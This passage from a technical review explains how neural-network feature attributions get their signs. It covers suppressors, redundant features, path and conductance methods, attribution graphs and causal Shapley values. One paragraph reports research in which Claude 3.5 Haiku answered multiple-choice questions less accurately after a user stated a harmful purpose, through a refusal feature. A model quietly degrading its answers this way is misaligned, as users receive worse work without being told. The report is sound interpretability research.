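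The accompanying proof uses covariances from the whole dataset, but giving nearby examples more weight changes those covariances. In the linear example, suppose s and d are normally distributed and an example's weight falls off as exp(−distance²/2). The pattern is then (2/3, −1/3) instead of (1, 0). In a very small neighbourhood, the pattern becomes proportional to the original weights, so the suppressor regains its full relative weight. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the features vary together, but narrow enough for a linear formula to fit the network.

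Gjølbye and colleagues also used two image benchmarks. One hides shapes like Tetris pieces in noise, and smoothing the noise turns background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was smoothed, simple edge detectors, which don't use the network, did as well or better. The other benchmark uses brain scans with artificial lesions. On these scans, the edge detectors failed in the examples shown, and PatternLocal's scores matched the lesions better than LIME's.

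These benchmarks provide little evidence about direction, because both accuracy measures use the absolute values of the scores. The researchers also tuned every method's settings on a separate set of images using the correct answers, which a user with a real network wouldn't have.

### Whether a suppressor counts as important

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should give a nonzero score only to features that are statistically associated with the target, which they call the statistical association property. Their argument is based on how people use explanations. A scientist looking for the causes of a disease, or a doctor checking whether a diagnosis is based on sensible evidence, will take a high score to mean that the feature is related to the disease. In the marker example, a clinician who sees a score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk.

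They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. The model's output, x1 − x2, equals s, which is statistically independent of x2. Subtracting x2 removes its influence from the result.

The opposing view is that an attribution should explain the model, and the model would give different outputs without x2. At the input (0, 1), only x2 differs from the baseline (0, 0), and the output is −1 instead of 0. The Sensitivity axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues use to defend Integrated Gradients, therefore requires a nonzero score for x2. The association property requires a score of zero because x2 has no association with the target, so no method can satisfy both.

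Standard faithfulness tests support the second view, because predictions get worse when a test removes the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues consider this a fault in the tests, though they acknowledge that deciding which inputs to drop from a model is a legitimate purpose. A developer making that decision needs to know how much accuracy the model would lose.

The association property also has a weakness, because it considers each feature separately. In the example with the function (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), neither x1 nor x2 alone is associated with the class, although together they help to determine it. Applied strictly, the property would require a score of zero for both. Counting associations that appear only when other features are known would solve this, but it would also allow nonzero scores for suppressors, because x2 in the marker example provides information about the target once x1 is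 known.

The second view is right about what the model computes, and a score of zero for a suppressor would be false. But the first view is right that a nonzero score can't settle what to do about the feature. If a hiring model has a nonzero weight for sex, the feature may serve as evidence about job performance, or it may correct another measurement for a difference between the sexes. An auditor would want to respond differently to each case, and needs the data as well as the model to tell which one applies.

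Removing a suppressor from a model can needlessly reduce its accuracy. *Feature salience* (2026) draws this conclusion about "correcting" image models that use a watermark to cancel the disturbance it causes in the pixels underneath. Using the watermark doesn't necessarily make these models worse on images without one. In the linear example, x1 − x2 still equals s when d is always zero.

### Redundant features

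Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and the target is x1. The output is then (w1 + w2) · x1, so any weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) give the same prediction for every case in the data.

Gradient descent chooses between them according to where it starts. Because the features are equal, both weights change by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes:

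| Starting weights | Difference w1 − w2 | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 3 | (2, −1) |

The sign of x2's weight in the second model describes how that model behaves, although the data did not determine it. If x2 rises from 1 to 2 while x1 stays at 1, the first model's output rises by 0.5 and the second's falls by 1. The training data contained no such case, because x1 and x2 were always equal.

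The same argument applies to the first layer of a deep network. The weights that connect two identical features to the same unit change by the same amount during training, so their difference keeps its random starting value. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which removes this effect because, of all the pairs of weights that sum to 1, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares.

Starting weights are usually small, so two copies of a feature rarely end up with opposite signs. In the linear model, x2 gets a negative weight only if its starting weight is more than 1 below that of x1. Opposite signs are much more likely with many copies. With 100 identical features, an equal share of the weight is only 0.01 each, so if their starting weights vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 46% end up negative. Neighbouring pixels in an image are often nearly identical,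 which may account for some of the speckle of positive and negative scores in heatmaps.

When features are nearly but not exactly equal, the data do determine the weights, but training can take a long time to reach them. Suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.99 and the target is still x1, so the correct weights are (1, 0). If training starts at (1.5, −1.5) with a step size of 0.2, the weight of x2 reaches about −1 within a dozen steps, then takes roughly 350 more to get halfway to zero. If training stops early, x2 keeps a negative weight because of where training started.

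### Accidents of training

A feature that is unrelated to everything else can also get a positive or negative weight by chance. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, such a feature typically has a correlation of about 0.03 with the target, either positive or negative, and a model can fit that correlation as if it were real.

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five small ReLU networks on 1,000 artificial examples with four features, one of which was irrelevant. The networks' typical errors on new data ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, small next to the target's standard deviation of 4.91, so there was little reason to prefer any one network. For the input that Laberge and colleagues examined, the three relevant features had positive SHAP values in all five networks, but the sign of the irrelevant feature's SHAP value differed between networks.

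Laberge and colleagues propose reporting a sign only if all sufficiently accurate models, known as the Rashomon set, agree on it. In one test, they fitted additive models to the prices of 1,446 houses. The cheapest house had no garage, and the best-fitting model gave the missing garage a negative score. But some models with nearly the same error gave it a positive score. The researchers had already removed strongly correlated features, so models can disagree this way even without near-duplicate features.

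When models agree on a feature's sign, the sign is less likely to be an accident, but the feature may still have no association with the target. In the marker example, every model that predicts perfectly has the weights (1, −1), so they all agree on the suppressor's sign. The calculation also requires a type of model whose whole set researchers can search, such as an additive model or a random forest. For a deep network, researchers can in practice retrain it several times and compare the signs, but this covers only a small part of the set. Another approach, training-data attribution, is to look for the training examples responsible for a prediction.

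### Why no single ranking fits all good models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related limit on rankings of features by importance. They consider three requirements:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it greater importance.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the class, such as all the networks that retraining could produce.
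- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions, which concerns their sum.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models disagree about the order of two features. Suppose one credit model gives more importance to income than to debt, and another gives more to debt. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps this order for the second model and is therefore unfaithful to that model.

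Caraker and colleagues also prove that such disagreements are inevitable if correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and training treats them alike. Correlation alone does not make them inevitable. In breast tumour data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained tree models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped ranks in only 2%.

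Small neural networks were less stable than the tree models. For 87% of feature pairs, the order changed in more than a tenth of comparisons, compared with 37% for the trees. When the researchers kept one network fixed and repeated only SHAP's sampling, this happened for 11% of pairs, so most of the instability came from the networks themselves. The trees' figure was inflated because each retraining also used a different split of the data, and it fell to 23% when the split was fixed.

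The theorem concerns measures of importance that are never negative, such as the average absolute SHAP value, so it does not directly apply to signs. Two models with the weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) rank their features in opposite orders, even though all the weights are positive. If developers force the output to rise with both features, retraining can still reverse the ranking but not the signs.

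The same reasoning applies to signs if two good models give a feature opposite signs. For example, the weight of x2 is 0.5 in the model (0.5, 0.5) and −1 in the model (2, −1), so no single sign is correct for both models.

For rankings, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting features as tied if the average doesn't separate them. Averaging signed scores can hide a feature's sign in the model in use. Two models with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2) average to (0.5, 0.5), which is positive for both features, although each model gives one of them a negative weight. If a bank used the first model but explained its decisions with the average, it would tell applicants that increasing x2 raises their score, when it actually lowers it.

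## Explaining a feature's direction from inside the network

A patient's age can reduce the predicted risk by activating a unit that lowers the prediction or by switching off a unit that raises it. An attribution score can be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which part of the computation was responsible. Several methods partly explain the direction of a feature's effect from inside a large network, but a full explanation is still an open problem.

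### Paths with positive and negative signs

In a ReLU network, the direction of a feature's effect can in principle be explained completely, because the feature's slope is the sum, over its active paths, of the product of the weights along each path. As the feature rises, a path pushes the output down if it has an odd number of negative weights and up if it has an even number. On a path with two negative weights, for example, the feature raises the output by suppressing a unit that was suppressing the output.

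In the small network f(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(x1) − 3 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), x1 affects the output through two paths, with weights +2 and −3. At (2, 1), both paths are active and the negative weight has the larger magnitude, so raising x1 lowers the output.

A large network has too many paths to list. With 10 hidden layers of 1,000 units each, every feature has 10^30 paths to the output, and about 10^27 of them are active if half the units in each layer are on. Many of these paths contribute positively to the slope and many contribute negatively, so most of the contributions cancel, and a short list of paths may not account for the slope's sign. The set of active paths also changes whenever the input crosses into another linear region. Practical methods therefore group the paths.

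### Conductance

One way is to group paths by the hidden unit they pass through. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use the chain rule to split each Integrated Gradients score among the units of a hidden layer. They call each part the unit's conductance:

conductance of unit h for feature i = (xi − baseline value) · average of (slope of the output for h · slope of h for xi)

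The average runs along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For the small network at (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the conductances are:

| | Through the first unit | Through the second unit | Integrated Gradients score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Total for the unit | +4 | −6 | −2 |

As with DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, x1's attribution of zero is the sum of +4 and −4. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in output, which is −2 here.

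Scores simpler than conductance can get the direction of a hidden unit's effect wrong. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so it can't show whether the unit raised or lowered the output. The average slope of the output with respect to the unit can also have the wrong sign. If a unit computes −x and the network outputs that value, moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The unit's conductance is −1, but the average slope is +1.

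Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception by switching off filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern in different places. Across 100 images, switching off an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters, chosen for their high conductance, was enough to change the prediction. In a second network, which classifies reviews as positive or negative, most filters contributed to only one sentiment, and some units responded to negation.

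Conductance has done less well on language models. On a benchmark of how well methods find the components a model needs for a task, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports an average score of 0.29 for conductance and 0.47 for another version of Integrated Gradients applied to internal components. Conductance also leaves some cancellation hidden in deep networks, because a unit's score adds up the contributions of all the paths through it.

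### Keeping positive and negative influences apart

A hospital's model might treat a normal temperature as a sign of lower risk, but ignore it if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In that case, many attribution methods would give both the temperature and the drug scores near zero, as if the model had never used them. *CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue for giving each feature separate scores for its positive and negative influence.

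CAFE carries both scores forward through the network. A positive weight keeps their signs, and a negative weight swaps them. This applies the rule for paths one layer at a time. At each nonlinear function, a setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the cancelled influence CAFE keeps. Biases get their own pair of scores.

In the small network at (2, 1), CAFE gives x1 the scores +4 and −6, x2 a score of −3, and the biases +3, which add up to −2. The −6 for x1 differs from the conductance of −4 because CAFE counts x1's full effect on the second unit and separately counts the bias that delayed the unit.

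A network for the XNOR problem (output 1 if two binary inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise) shows what the setting does:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

At (1, 1) the features cancel inside both units, and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. Gradient times input, LRP, both DeepLIFT rules and Integrated Gradients give both features a score of zero. With the setting at 1, CAFE gives each feature two scores, +1 and −1, and gives the bias +1.

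On artificial data in which some features cancel others, CAFE's typical error with this setting was 0.35 to 0.52 for ReLU networks, compared with 1.12 to 1.59 for the best competing method. This test checked the positive and negative scores only when combined into one number. On real data the advantage was much smaller, and intermediate settings usually worked better. Dejl and colleagues leave convolutional networks and transformers to future work.

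### Interaction scores

CAFE shows that a feature pushed both ways but not which other feature was responsible. Interaction scores address this. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduce Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients twice. The score of x1 is itself a function of the inputs, so the method can compute how much each feature contributed to that score. For two different features with baseline x′, the result is

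Γij = (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) · ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

where α and β both run from 0 to 1. The second derivative measures how fast the slope for one feature changes as the other changes. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so this derivative is zero everywhere except at the borders between them, where it doesn't exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores, which doesn't require retraining.

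For the small network at (2, 1), the scores approach these values as the approximation gets closer to a ReLU:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| x2 | −0.73 | −1.27 |

Each row adds up to the feature's Integrated Gradients score, so x1's score of zero is the sum of its own positive effect and a negative interaction with x2. The two interaction entries total −1.46, whereas switching the features on and off gave −3, because the two methods define interaction differently.

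DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence. The interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive, although "bad" alone was negative. A simpler network classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence and showed mostly negative interactions. The interaction scores show that DistilBERT had learned how negation works in this phrase, but they don't show which of its units carry out the reversal. They are also hard to read for long inputs, since a text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs of tokens.

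### Inhibition and maximally tense images

A network that recognises bananas needs a way to avoid responding to a duck's yellow bill. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies how negative weights provide it. Negative weights matter most when they cancel positive evidence. The images that give a unit its most negative sum may not reveal this, because a ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so sums of −1 and −100 have the same effect on the rest of the network.

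The researchers therefore look for images that both strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit. They score every unit in an earlier layer by gradient times activation, then total the positive and negative scores separately. An image is maximally tense if both totals are large. For a unit in Inception that detects curves, some tense images contain one curve whose orientation excites the unit and another, elsewhere, whose orientation inhibits it. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from the same part of the image. To separate them, the researchers generate new images that exaggerate only what excites the unit or only what inhibits it.

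Strong inhibition sometimes cancels interference between concepts instead of reflecting evidence against something. Networks can represent more concepts than they have units by letting concepts share units, which researchers call superposition. An unrelated concept can then partly excite a unit, and negative weights counteract this. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that compute the absolute values of six numbers, a task that takes 12 hidden units to do exactly. With 12 units, each number influenced only its own output, but with fewer, each number also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

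In Inception's deeper layers, the same images tended to be tense for many units, as superposition would predict. So a negative influence inside a network can cancel noise without being evidence against the outcome, as a suppressor variable does among the inputs.

### Attribution graphs for language models

Superposition makes the individual units of a language model hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with the learned internal features of a second network, a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Only a few of its internal features are active at a time. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features are active on a typical token. Researchers label an internal feature by looking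 at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes.

An attribution graph shows how the active internal features combine to produce one token. Each connection, or edge, has a signed strength:

edge from s to t = activation of s · sum over the linear paths from s to t

This is again a sum over paths, but the paths now connect units that a person may be able to interpret. An activation is never negative, so an edge between two internal features is negative exactly when its path sum is negative. For example, when the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

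The sums are linear only because the method holds parts of the model fixed. It freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its internal values. It also adds error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Without error terms or freezing, the transcoder version of a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. With both, the outputs match exactly on the prompt being analyzed, but the model and its replacement may still compute them differently. The method also removes the weaker nodes and edges so that a person can read the graph.

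*ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own MLP units and modifies the model so that gradient times input adds up correctly.

An attribution graph is a hypothesis, and researchers test it by changing internal features in the original model. In the basketball example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the "Michael Jordan" features. This greatly affected the output but had much less effect on the features for "sport", which is consistent with the two separate routes in the graph. Across many pairs of internal features, the graph's measure of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. However, that measure discards the signs of the edges, so the correlation provides little evidence about the direction of the effects.

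*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tests the signs on related graphs. For the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, it compares the edge's sign with the effect of increasing the source feature. The signs agreed in at least 95% of cases on every graph. These are direct effects of one internal feature on another. Effects over many layers are harder to predict because the replacement model's errors build up.

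Negative influences are also easy to miss because the graph normally shows only active internal features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the prompt contains a familiar name. For a question about Michael Jordan, these features are inactive and so don't appear in the graph, even though their suppression helps explain why the model answers. Researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

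Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed hide other negative influences, which act by changing attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses such interactions to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question after the user stated a harmful purpose. On 129 questions, the stated purpose lowered its accuracy from 100% to 48.1%. A refusal feature interacted negatively with features that detect harm, and this reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back up to 93%.

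### Two negative influences that add up to a "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a longer chain of negative influences in Gemma3-27B, an open language model. The researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to the model's internal state and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered yes in about 39% of trials with an injection and never in trials without one.

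To find out why, the researchers scored each internal feature by its direct effect on the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". They called the 200 features with the most negative scores gates. Many gates were most active without an injection, and features in earlier layers suppressed them when there was one. The injection therefore affects "Yes" through two negative links, one from the earlier features to the gates and one from the gates to "Yes".

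The researchers tested both links:

- **From the gates to the answer:** Resetting the gates to their level without an injection cut the rate of "yes" answers from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' levels from trials with an injection into trials without one raised the rate from zero to as much as 25.1%.
- **From the earlier features to a gate:** Resetting the earlier features roughly doubled the activation of the top-ranked gate, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts.

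The evidence is stronger for the gates than for any particular feature that suppresses them. Hundreds of thousands of earlier features take part in the suppression, and resetting the top-ranked ones reduced the rate of "yes" answers only modestly. Signed scores also need to be tested by experiment, because resetting the 200 features with the most positive scores for "Yes" made no meaningful difference to the answers.

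A negative influence can also be real but have no visible effect when researchers reverse it alone. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced one in the image generator FLUX.1, where an internal feature active on the word "dog" suppresses features for cats. On prompts about dogs, reversing this influence alone produced no cats in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images, even with weaker changes to each. Removing the suppression of cat features therefore had a visible effect only when the dog features were weakened too.

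### Which training examples gave a feature its sign

A traced path shows how a network produces a negative effect, but not how training created that path. Training-data attribution methods look for the training examples responsible. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes.

Take a linear model with one feature, no bias and three training examples (x, y): (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (3, −2). The best weight is the sum of the products x·y divided by the sum of the squares x²:

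w = (1 + 1 − 6) / (1 + 1 + 9) = −0.36

Without the third example, the weight is +1. That example alone gave the feature its negative sign.

Retraining a large network once for every example would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model instead. For any quantity q that depends on the weights, removing one of n examples changes it by approximately

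change in q ≈ (1/n) · (slope of q) · H⁻¹ · (slope of that example's loss)

Here the slopes are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If q is a feature's slope or attribution score, the formula estimates how much each training example pushed that score up or down, which connects training-data attribution to feature attribution.

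The estimate can still get the final sign wrong. In the example with three points, it predicts that removing the third point would move the weight from −0.36 to −0.12, but the weight actually becomes +1. The formula assumes that removing an example changes the model only slightly. This assumption is least accurate for unusual examples, which are the most likely to have determined a sign. The formula is also harder to apply to deep networks, because H is enormous and training may not have reached a minimum of the loss.

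Another combination, training-feature attribution, finds influential training examples and highlights the parts that made them influential. This can expose a misleading word in the training data, but it doesn't identify the internal path that the word helped to create.

Studies have so far linked internal mechanisms mainly to stages and types of training. The Qwen3 failure study, for instance, compared attributions across Olmo checkpoints but did not trace the changes to training examples. In Gemma, the top-ranked gate responded much more weakly to injections before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic found that the stated harmful purpose did not affect its model before post-training, but leaves open whether specific training examples produced the mechanism.

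*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also retrains another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, on different selections of data. It measures the ability as the rate of "yes" answers with an injection minus the rate without one. The ability appeared when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing any one subject area from these pairs left a difference of 8.3 to 14.2 percentage points, and training on a single area produced a difference of 3.8 to 14.9 points, so no area was necessary even though each was sufficient to some extent. When many examples can each teach the same thing, removing any one of them changes little, so a method that scores examples one at a time could give all of them a score near zero.

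## How attribution differs from causal explanation

Anyone with access to a model can change one of its inputs and see how the output changes. Predicting what would happen if the real quantity changed, such as what a patient eats, takes knowledge that the model may not contain. Sarpong and Commey call confusing the model's response with the real-world effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. Attribution scores often fail to show even how the model would respond to a change, as the impossibility theorem proves, but a perfect account of the model still wouldn't settle what would happen if the real quantity changed.

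### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who should have fasted before a blood glucose test for diabetes but ate breakfast. In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

Here C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfasts contain 60 g on average, and people with and without diabetes eat the same breakfasts. For a reading of 130, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

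| Carbohydrate eaten | Typical reading without diabetes | Typical reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 93 | 133 | 99.4% |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 21% |
| 100 g | 125 | 165 | 0.04% |

After a 60 g breakfast, a reading of 130 lies about halfway between the two typical values, so the probability stays fairly close to the overall rate of 15%. After 100 g, breakfast alone explains the reading. The best possible model has the logit

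0.4·G − 0.16·C − 43.7

Carbohydrate is a suppressor variable, like sex in the earlier blood marker example, and its negative weight subtracts the part of the reading due to breakfast.

Suppose the patient ate 60 g of carbohydrate and has a glucose reading of 130. Raising the model's carbohydrate input to 100 g while keeping glucose fixed lowers the prediction from 21% to 0.04%. This edit describes a patient who ate 60 g but wrote 100 g on the form. If the patient had really eaten 40 g more, the reading would have been 16 points higher. The logit would have changed by 0.4 · 16 − 0.16 · 40 = 0, so the prediction would have stayed at 21%. The patient's chance of having diabetes would also have stayed the same, since breakfast has no effect on the disease in this example.

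Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to be ill, so the negative sign is right for prediction but wrong as health advice.

### Colliders

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the breakfast example, breakfast and diabetes both have arrows to glucose, so glucose is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Two causes of a collider can be unrelated in the whole population but related among cases where the collider has the same value. Among patients with a reading of 130, those who ate little mostly have diabetes and those who ate a lot mostly don't, because either cause can account for the reading.

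Collider bias can even reverse the sign of a real risk factor's attribution. Martin and Haufe simulate patients whose body mass index (BMI) raises both their risk of diabetes and their blood sugar. The features are BMI, current glucose and average blood sugar. Among patients with the same blood sugar, those with a high BMI are less likely to have diabetes, because their BMI accounts for part of their blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values therefore tend to be negative for a high BMI, although BMI alone is positively associated with diabetes in the same data. A patient who read these values as advice might conclude that gaining weight protects against diabetes.

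The numbers alone are not enough to distinguish this case from one where a feature actually protects people. The two cases differ in the direction of the arrows in their causal graphs, and observational data usually fit several graphs equally well.

### cc-Shapley values

Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value that uses the causal graph. For the patient who ate 100 g of carbohydrate and has a glucose reading of 130, the conditional Shapley values follow from four probabilities of diabetes: 15% with neither feature known, 15% with only carbohydrate known, 17.7% with only glucose known and 0.04% with both known. Adding carbohydrate first doesn't change the probability, and adding it after glucose lowers the probability by 17.7 percentage points, so its score is the average, about −9 points. Glucose scores about −6 points because 130 is a low reading after such a large breakfast.

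The −9 comes entirely from the step where glucose is already known, which is where the collider has its effect. Causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values, replace that step. The other features are no longer observed at their values but set to them:

contribution of feature j = E[Y | xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

E is an average, S is the set of other features that come before j, and do(S) means that someone sets those features from outside, regardless of their usual causes. If a doctor brought every patient's glucose to 130 by infusion, the reading would give no information about diabetes, and knowing about breakfast would not help to interpret it. Carbohydrate therefore gets a cc-Shapley value of 0. Glucose keeps its value of −6 because nothing in the example influences breakfast, so setting breakfast to 100 g gives the same probabilities as observing 100 g.

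The two scores now add up to −6 points, although the probability is 15 points below average. Martin and Haufe deliberately give up completeness because it would require assigning the remaining −9 points to some feature.

They also tested the approach on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features, measuring in each how one feature's weight changed when they added a second feature. When the second feature acted almost purely as a collider, observing it usually moved the weight far from its original value, while setting it by intervention left the weight unchanged. In this test, an algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, which was possible because the systems were linear and had a suitable type of noise.

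Someone generally has to supply the graph, and the method assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the measured ones. It also needs two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features. It doesn't suit images because a given pixel has no fixed meaning across pictures.

Despite its name, a cc-Shapley value isn't the effect of changing a feature. In the breakfast example, high glucose generally gets positive scores, but lowering a patient's glucose with insulin doesn't remove the diabetes. Another variant, do-Shapley, sets every feature by intervention, including the one it scores, and measures the change in the real outcome. It gives both features a score of zero. Martin and Haufe criticize do-Shapley for this because glucose is clearly informative about diabetes. But zero is the correct score for both features if a patient wants to know what to change.

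### What an absent feature should mean

cc-Shapley values describe the process that produced the data and not any particular trained model. For trained models, researchers have argued since 2019 about a related choice, which is how to fill in the features that are absent from a Shapley calculation. The main options are conditional Shapley values, which preserve the correlations between features, and random-baseline ones, which break them and also go by the name interventional.

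Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that ignores one of its two inputs, f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data the two features are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The input to explain is (1, 1):

| Features present | Average output, conditional | Average output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
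| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ only when only x2 is known. In the conditional version, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so the scores are (0.25, 0.25), compared with (0.5, 0) in the interventional version.

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional scores with a causal argument. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. The real features may influence one another in unknown ways, but changing one entered number leaves the others unchanged. The calculation relies on only one causal fact, that the inputs determine the output. Setting some inputs and averaging over the usual values of the rest is therefore an intervention on the model. The original SHAP paper presented the conditional average as the goal and the interventional average as a convenient approximation. Janzing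 and colleagues argue that the interventional average is the correct one, and that attempts to improve on it made SHAP worse.

The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that may never occur. In the example, it needs the output at (0, 1), although the two features are always equal. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses age and whether a person has a driving licence. The calculation can combine an age under 16 with having a licence. A network has not been trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

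Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem and still prefers the interventional version. He shows that, for two features, the conditional scores are the average of the scores from two causal models, one in which x1 causes x2 and one in which x2 causes x1. For f = x1, giving all the credit to the cause yields (0.5, 0) if x1 causes x2 and (0, 0.5) if x2 causes x1, which average to (0.25, 0.25). The conditional version therefore treats a correlation as if it were causation in both directions.

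That criticism applies to anyone who reads the conditional scores causally. As a statement about information, 0.25 for x2 is correct, since learning x2 reveals the output. The practical problem is also more serious for signs than Rozenfeld allows. The model 2x1 − x2 fits this data as well as the model x1 does, like the redundant weights (2, −1) earlier. Its interventional scores at (1, 1) are +1 and −0.5, while its conditional scores are again (0.25, 0.25). An auditor who expects applicants to change one feature without the other needs to know about the negative sign, but someone who will only apply the model to cases like the training data doesn't need to.

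### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, criticize interventional Shapley values for recording only a feature's direct effect on the model. A root cause that acts only through other features therefore gets no credit. For example, a genetic marker that raises blood pressure would score zero in a model that uses blood pressure but not the marker itself.

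Causal Shapley values set the present features by intervention in the real world, and then let the absent ones respond as a causal graph says they would. For f = x1 at (1, 1), the answer now depends on why the features are equal:

| Why x1 and x2 are equal | Causal Shapley value of x1 | Causal Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x1 causes x2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Something else causes both | 0.5 | 0 |

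In the top row, the 0.25 for x2 is an indirect effect, since setting x2 to 1 makes x1 equal 1 as well.

Heskes and colleagues use bicycle rentals to show why indirect effects matter. Season affects temperature, and temperature affects rentals. Suppose a linear model predicts 100 more rentals for every degree and doesn't use the season directly. Two days are both 2 °C colder than the yearly average, so the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than usual for each. One is in winter, when the temperature is typically 10 °C below the yearly average, and the other is in autumn, when it is typically 2 °C above:

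| | Winter day: season | Winter day: temperature | Autumn day: season | Autumn day: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal | −500 | +300 | +100 | −300 |

The interventional scores are the same for both days. The causal score for temperature is positive in winter because the day was mild for the season, and negative in autumn because the day was cool for the season. Asymmetric scores, a further variant, assign all of the root cause's indirect effect to the root cause, so the winter scores become −1,000 and +800. Heskes and colleagues found the same pattern in a tree-based model of rentals in Washington, D.C., when they compared a day in October with a day in December, both at about 13 °C.

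The method can work with a partial ordering of the features, such as "season before weather", and a judgement about whether features at the same level influence one another or share a cause. Errors in that ordering carry over into the scores. The asymmetric variant is especially sensitive, because even an arrow with no effect can change its scores. For a network that computes XOR, adding such an arrow from x1 to x2 changes the scores from (0.25, 0.25) to (0, 0.5) when the output is 1.

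Causal Shapley values still explain the model's output, not the outcome in the world. For the patient with the 100 g breakfast, they give carbohydrate about −19 points, which is more negative than the conditional score. The score is negative even though the graph correctly shows that breakfast raises glucose, because the model lowers its prediction when carbohydrate rises and glucose stays the same.

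### Asthma and pneumonia

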